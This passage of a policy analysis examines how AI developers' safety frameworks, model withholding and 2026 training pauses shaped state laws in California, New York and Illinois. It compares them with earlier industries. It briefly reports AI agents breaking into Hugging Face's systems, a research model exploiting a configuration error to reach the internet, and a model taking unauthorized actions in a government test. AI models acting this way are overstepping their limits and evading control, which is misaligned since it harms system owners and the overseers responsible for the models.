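| Protection of model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
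| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Some of the wording in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks is very similar. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI's threshold covers help for novices, whom it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI may have taken the wording from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from the same outside experts.

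Other companies used the format for different risks. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes. Most of the other frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that automates AI research.

The promise to stop also spread, but unevenly. Eleven of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting release or development, and six set conditions for both. Meta is unusually direct, saying it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but not for halting development. METR recorded only whether a framework contained such conditions, and each company decides for itself whether its model has met them.

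### What the state laws require

California first considered a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down immediately, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. A year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill also by Wiener.

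SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. Developers must also report serious incidents and publish information about each new model.

The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature had also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

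Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law requires a justification for any important change, but no regulator has to accept that justification.

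New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The negotiations also removed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal to heavy industry influence.

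Illinois brought audits back when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same basic template, although some details differ.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
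| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

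The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can find out whether it did, but a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts gives the auditor nothing to check. The audit could therefore give companies a reason to promise less, unless customers or officials begin to penalize vague frameworks.

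### Europe and Washington

The European Union comes closer to requiring a level of safety. AI companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This keeps something like the promise to stop, which the state laws leave out, but the companies still write the criteria. They also send their plans privately to regulators, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs.

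The United States has no equivalent national law. President Trump's administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers and tried to deter it with an executive order in December 2025. Illinois passed a law anyway. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Governor Pritzker thought Congress and the president should pass similar legislation.

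Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had put forward a federal proposal by July 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), encouraged states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism." In September, he was still urging Congress to pass mandatory requirements before it adjourned. Amodei was also calling for legislation in late November.

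### Whether lawmakers were copying the companies

California's drafters said they were building on what companies had already promised. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from after the bill passed, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field." Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, had used almost the same words in July 2025 and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had made the commitments.

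At the signing, Wiener also credited the governor's experts, saying that SB 53 responded to their recommendations (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The two explanations are compatible, since the experts drew partly on what companies had reported about their own models.

The laws drew more on the companies' written safety frameworks than on their restraint. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that much of SB 53 requires what large developers already claimed to do. But a company that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty. The law also goes beyond voluntary frameworks, including by requiring companies to report incidents to the state and by protecting whistleblowers.

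In a blog post quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Anthropic argued for the bill partly on the grounds that, without a law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete." Five months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic cited competition as a reason to weaken its own safety policy.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

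Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was the replacement argument, that less careful rivals would continue if it stopped.

The announcement also gave inconclusive testing as a reason. Anthropic had expected to use its thresholds to show the world when a model had become dangerous, but the results were often unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

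The company had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but found that they had moved slowly. Some safeguards that later models might need were more than any one company could put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait in the more likely case,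 where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. An April update clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added a list of safety goals and regular public reports on the risks of the company's models, with outside review in some circumstances. GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But the company had earlier committed to strong security against theft by foreign governments for more capable models, and version 3.0 changed that commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

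The company also removed the threshold that required it to make a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for a model to reach either threshold.

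### Replies to the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the promise to pause was binding. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. The promise had therefore been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic removed it.

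Critics worried about the example this set. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding any new reports. GovAI still came to see the update more favorably, because it thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company was unlikely to keep.

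OpenAI did not publicly give up its promise in the following months. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its framework required. Google had retreated before Anthropic did. Wildeford noted in 2025 that Google cited competition when it dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

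SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic made the change, did not prevent it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations. This separation lets a company set ambitious voluntary goals without risking a fine for missing them, but a regulator may then be enforcing a less ambitious document than the one the company is known for.

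### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

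The size threshold is good evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic still supported the bill, though the change would have removed much of the benefit if the company had wanted to burden startups. When New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk.

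The charge is more plausible if it concerns Anthropic's large competitors, but a law that lets each company write its own standard is a poor way to raise rivals' costs. Brookings estimated that SB 53's main duties covered about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Compliance would cost Anthropic little because it already did most of what the bill required. But these competitors had also published frameworks, and they could decide how demanding to make them. The maximum fine for a violation is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

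Audits could favor the largest companies somewhat more, because part of the cost is the same for companies of any size. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost about 0.8 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $600 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A developer just over the threshold would have more reason to object than OpenAI or Google. But the law covers so few companies that this is unlikely to have been a major reason for supporting it.

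The developers' positions changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was the only major developer that clearly endorsed SB 53. Wharton reports that OpenAI and Meta acknowledged good points in SB 53 without endorsing it, and that they and Google wanted federal legislation to block state AI laws. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which overstates the company's position in 2025.

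By 2026 OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting Illinois's audits. Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed them because there were no established auditors or standards. Another group, TechNet, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations," according to the Springfield Business Journal.

OpenAI's support for state laws fits a strategy other than raising rivals' costs. A company that expects regulation may prefer to help establish a moderate national standard before a stricter one gains support, much as the models of pre-emption predict. Lehane asked states to keep to a few common elements and warned against "policy creep." But by September he was also asking for mandatory federal testing and independent assessment, which would go beyond the state laws.

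### What governments might have done anyway

Governments were pressing AI companies for safety commitments before Anthropic published its policy. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. That autumn the British government was promoting what it called responsible capability scaling as it prepared to host the first AI safety summit. METR was also discussing its proposal with several organizations, so another company might well have published a similar policy within months.

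The order in which companies published their frameworks suggests that Anthropic's example and government pressure both mattered. OpenAI published only three months after Anthropic, before the Seoul promise. Google DeepMind published eight months after Anthropic, days before the Seoul summit. Most of the others acted only after governments asked them to. Anthropic's claim that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind is therefore plausible, but its example alone probably does not explain why Meta or Amazon followed.

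California's legislators might also have required safety protocols without it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, and the bill would have required much more than either company was doing. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the experts Newsom convened after vetoing the bill made recommendations that mostly resembled the policies he had rejected, apart from legal liability.

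Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the form of the rules than in the decision to regulate. Capability thresholds linked to safeguards appear in its 2023 policy, then in other companies' frameworks, and later in SB 53 and the European code. SB 53's computing threshold came from the government, since it matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The existing frameworks also gave legislators a requirement that large developers could not easily call impossible. That probably made a law easier to pass after the veto of SB 1047, but it may also have made it easier to settle for one that required little more than the companies were already promising.

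## AI models withheld and training delayed

Besides publishing safety frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back since 2019, and in 2026 both also stopped some of their training.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | The larger versions of GPT-2 | Up to nine months |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | The first version of Claude | About a year |
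| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public | Two months, until it released a similar model |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
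| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop better ones | 14 days |

Only the first two episodes are old enough to show what rivals did within a year. The others are between a few days and eight months old, so it is too early to judge whether they will set a standard.

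### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little money. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

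A few developers followed. That August, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. But OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. For roughly the last ten weeks of OpenAI's delay, anyone could download a comparable model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests the danger was smaller than it had feared.

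Releasing a model in steadily larger versions became neither an industry norm nor a legal requirement. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it, and most leading developers did the same with their strongest models. This gave them revenue as well as some control over misuse. Others, including Meta, later published whole models at once. Giving a model to a few trusted users first has lasted better, and companies returned to it in 2026 for models that can hack.

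### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first widely popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year, although Anthropic was little known and might not have attracted as many.

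Anthropic's decision led to no rule, and rivals could not copy it because the company had not announced it. SC Johnson, by contrast, advertised its withdrawal from CFCs in The New York Times. Microsoft and Google instead followed the example of ChatGPT, and both announced chatbots in February 2023. Google had kept a similar system from the general public until then.

If Anthropic could have released Claude in June 2022, its restraint delayed the race to sell chatbots by five or six months at most, because OpenAI had started the race by then anyway. This fits the replacement argument well.

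### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

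The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. A developer with a lead of that size is less likely to lose customers by holding a model back, because customers who have to wait two months cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere.

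In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI rated its next model, Astra, as its first at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public but to offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more people working on cyber defense.

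This resembles what Anthropic did, but there is little evidence that OpenAI copied it. OpenAI's own safety framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level, and the company had been strengthening its protections against hacking since February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It is less clear whether Google adopted anything similar. The state laws on safety frameworks leave such decisions to the companies.

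### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, OpenAI warned that its Astra model, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to slow one of its own models because of hacking risks.

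OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) cited both developments as reasons for a pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The delay to Astra was short, since OpenAI unveiled the model within four weeks of its first warning.

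OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI was responding to its own failures both times, and it began to discuss a joint effort only after the first pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement might be difficult. Three days later, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that he thought focusing more on safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

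Some of this restraint may not have been fully voluntary. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI may have had a legal duty to hold Astra back until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI also had to keep its staff. Several of its safety leaders had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

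### Did Anthropic follow OpenAI?

In mid-August Anthropic still argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

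The dates suggest that Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's pause. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic's pause must have begun before OpenAI announced its own on August 18. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pause, but it probably did not cause the pause itself. Anthropic had also probably paused some training by the time it argued that no pause was necessary, though it may have meant a different kind of pause. The two companies had similar accidents in the same summer and reacted in similar ways, much as many aerosol makers responded to the same public alarm in 1975.

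Some people in the industry credited an employee petition instead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses were a success for the petition but hoped that next time companies would act before an accident.

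Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies had not yet used the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic next delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage of Amodei's November 30 essay that announced the delay. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January so that it could improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and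 that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this had pushed back some launches. He gave no end date. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

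Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival kept going, the delay would halve that lead. As Lotz noted, the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. New investors therefore learned almost immediately that the company was holding products back.

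How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to its employees', so they may also be able to check.

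### Why six weeks might gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Each day that Anthropic delays the run would postpone them by one to two hours.

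The estimate is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so they should be able to start the run in January with better methods than they had in November. That may make up for much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland's group estimated that, if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less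 capable.

All these figures are uncertain, and critics wanted much more. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Lifland and his colleagues believe making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei himself had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

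The estimate of two to three days measures only the delay. It leaves out the benefits of better security, which could stop a thief from copying the model, and of any improvement in alignment. It also leaves out Anthropic's influence on other companies and governments, one of Amodei's main reasons for acting.

A small influence on legislation could matter as much as the training delay itself. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimated that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's example would therefore postpone it by about three days on average if it made such a law 5 percentage points more likely.

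Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to stay ahead to set a good example, it also induces others to race.

### How rivals and governments have responded

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the statement appeared hours after the essay and that Altman also called for limits on how far superintelligent AI could surpass people. OpenAI had been calling for industry standards since September, so Anthropic's delay may have affected the statement's timing more than its content.

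The clearest sign of government support so far is for a different measure, Anthropic's September commitment to admit outside evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House has since urged the whole industry to take similar steps in its Accord on Super Intelligence, though this is only a recommendation.

The summer's accidents also changed what OpenAI wanted from lawmakers. On September 9, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including one to create standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted a rule requiring developers to notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into.

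On September 4, 2026, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on leading developers to negotiate an agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. Independent third parties would verify the agreement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office. The legislators stressed that the pact would not replace laws or international action.

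They cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. Their call came almost three months before Anthropic announced its training delay, so the delay cannot have inspired it. At the end of November, OpenAI was still proposing a starting point for shared standards, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on a pact.

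## Whether frontier AI shares the conditions

AI developers have restrained themselves by adopting safeguards and by delaying more capable models. The history suggests that safeguards will spread more easily, because a company can keep selling its product while it publishes test results, protects its model weights or limits a model's hacking abilities to trusted users. A company that delays a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell in the meantime.

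The table compares both kinds with the earlier cases on nine conditions that may have helped restraint spread. Each entry is a judgment, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Condition | Aerosols | DuPont | Seat belts | Gasoline | BP | Timber and fish | AI safeguards | Slower AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is cheap or a substitute exists | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
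| First mover gains under a common rule | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Slightly | Unclear |
| Producers are few | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | For now | For now |
| Outsiders can check compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Buyers, insurers or investors reward it | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Officials are already considering a rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
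| The harm is visible | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The rule reaches foreign rivals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| The commitment lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Too early |
| *Outcome: a binding rule for the industry* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

### What each kind of restraint costs

Publishing test results costs a developer little, and a model with restricted hacking abilities can still do everything else its customers pay for. Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, cost more. No company can yet keep out the most skilled state hackers.

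The cost of delaying a model depends mostly on what rivals do. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a month and a new model would add $1 billion a month. If every developer waits two months, the delay costs this one $2 billion. If it waits alone and rivals' better models take a fifth of its existing sales for a year, it loses another $9.6 billion. A rule binding every developer would therefore remove most of the cost. BP was in a worse position, because any effective climate law would have reduced its oil sales.

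It is less clear who would gain from a common limit on training. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. If everyone slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. But the waiting period he proposes, in the passage Lifland quotes, would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities." A company only catching up might not have to wait. The rule would then burden the leader most, so it would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs. The leader would also have a commercial reason to stop supporting it.

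### A small industry that is hard to inspect

Dean Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the few firms building frontier AI also lead their industry in market share and resources, so others are likely to treat their practices as a benchmark. The CFC industry was similarly small, with fewer than six major producers. But CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a single developer that publishes its weights can supply the whole world.

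A small group should also reach agreement more easily, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, CFC producers reported their output through their trade association. Scientists could compare such reports with measurements of the air. In 2018 those measurements showed that someone was making CFC-11 again, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China.

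AI leaves no comparable trace, since satellites can photograph a data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," a line that Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He proposes embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

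Proposals also differ on what evaluators would check. Amodei would block models whose capabilities had outrun their safety. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks that, given the state of the science, decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgments. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but a company that finds better methods can make faster progress with the same amount, so a cap could become too loose without anyone breaking it.

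### Buyers, insurers and investors

Buyers have made another high-risk industry more careful. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* describes how large drug companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Four companies controlled 80 percent of that market. Corporate customers could ask AI developers for test results in the same way, and Amodei says customers sometimes push developers toward better practices. But a bank that buys an AI model mainly wants to avoid leaks and errors in its own systems, and has much less reason to care whether the developer's next model could help someone attack a power grid.

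Insurers would care about such an attack if they had to pay for it. LawAI, a legal research group, compares them to an insurer that covers a whole neighborhood and so gains from precautions no single homeowner would pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that insurers can inspect companies, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover careless ones, and lobby for stricter laws. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

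Most existing insurance policies would not cover an AI catastrophe. Trout finds that they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. That would pay for 5 percent of the damage from a $400 billion AI accident. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

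Insurers are also withdrawing from more ordinary AI risks. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help revive the market, but mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster.

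Even a healthy insurance market would probably reward safeguards more than delay. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $40 million a year, so a safeguard that halved the risk would justify cutting the annual premium by about $20 million. That could pay for a lot of testing, but it is tiny compared with the $1 billion a month from a new model in the earlier example.

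Trout proposes making catastrophe coverage compulsory and encouraging the major developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have reason to watch them closely. A single mutual would also prevent insurers from competing for customers by charging too little for risk, as they have in other markets. A slightly higher premium would not delay a dangerous model, but the mutual might if it could refuse a developer legally required coverage.

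There is little evidence yet that investors reward delay. Anthropic's shareholders have known about its training delay for less than a week.

### Visible harm and official attention

The ozone hole prompted governments to act before scientists had proved what caused it. The closest AI equivalent is the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei admits is easy to dismiss because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

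Loke found that voluntary efforts succeeded where events had made a danger seem plausible. Efforts in nanotechnology, where such events were largely missing, failed. The problem may be harder for AI. Ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to respond after they had seen it, but an AI accident that convinced everyone might itself be the catastrophe. But researchers can provoke dangerous behavior in controlled tests, which gives officials some evidence without an accident.

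State and European laws on safety frameworks already regulate safeguards. Limits on training speed are at an earlier stage, but Amodei's requests show how quickly the discussion has moved. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, and by November he wanted a legal limit on training speed.

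### Reaching foreign rivals

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because American officials could assure it that the treaty would give European producers no competitive advantage. The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out and, from 1993, from selling CFCs to them. *Lessons from Ozone*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that by the early 1990s the treaty covered enough of the world economy to make staying out costly. The treaty also had a fund to help developing countries that joined. By 2023 it had paid out more than $4 billion, with China among the largest recipients.

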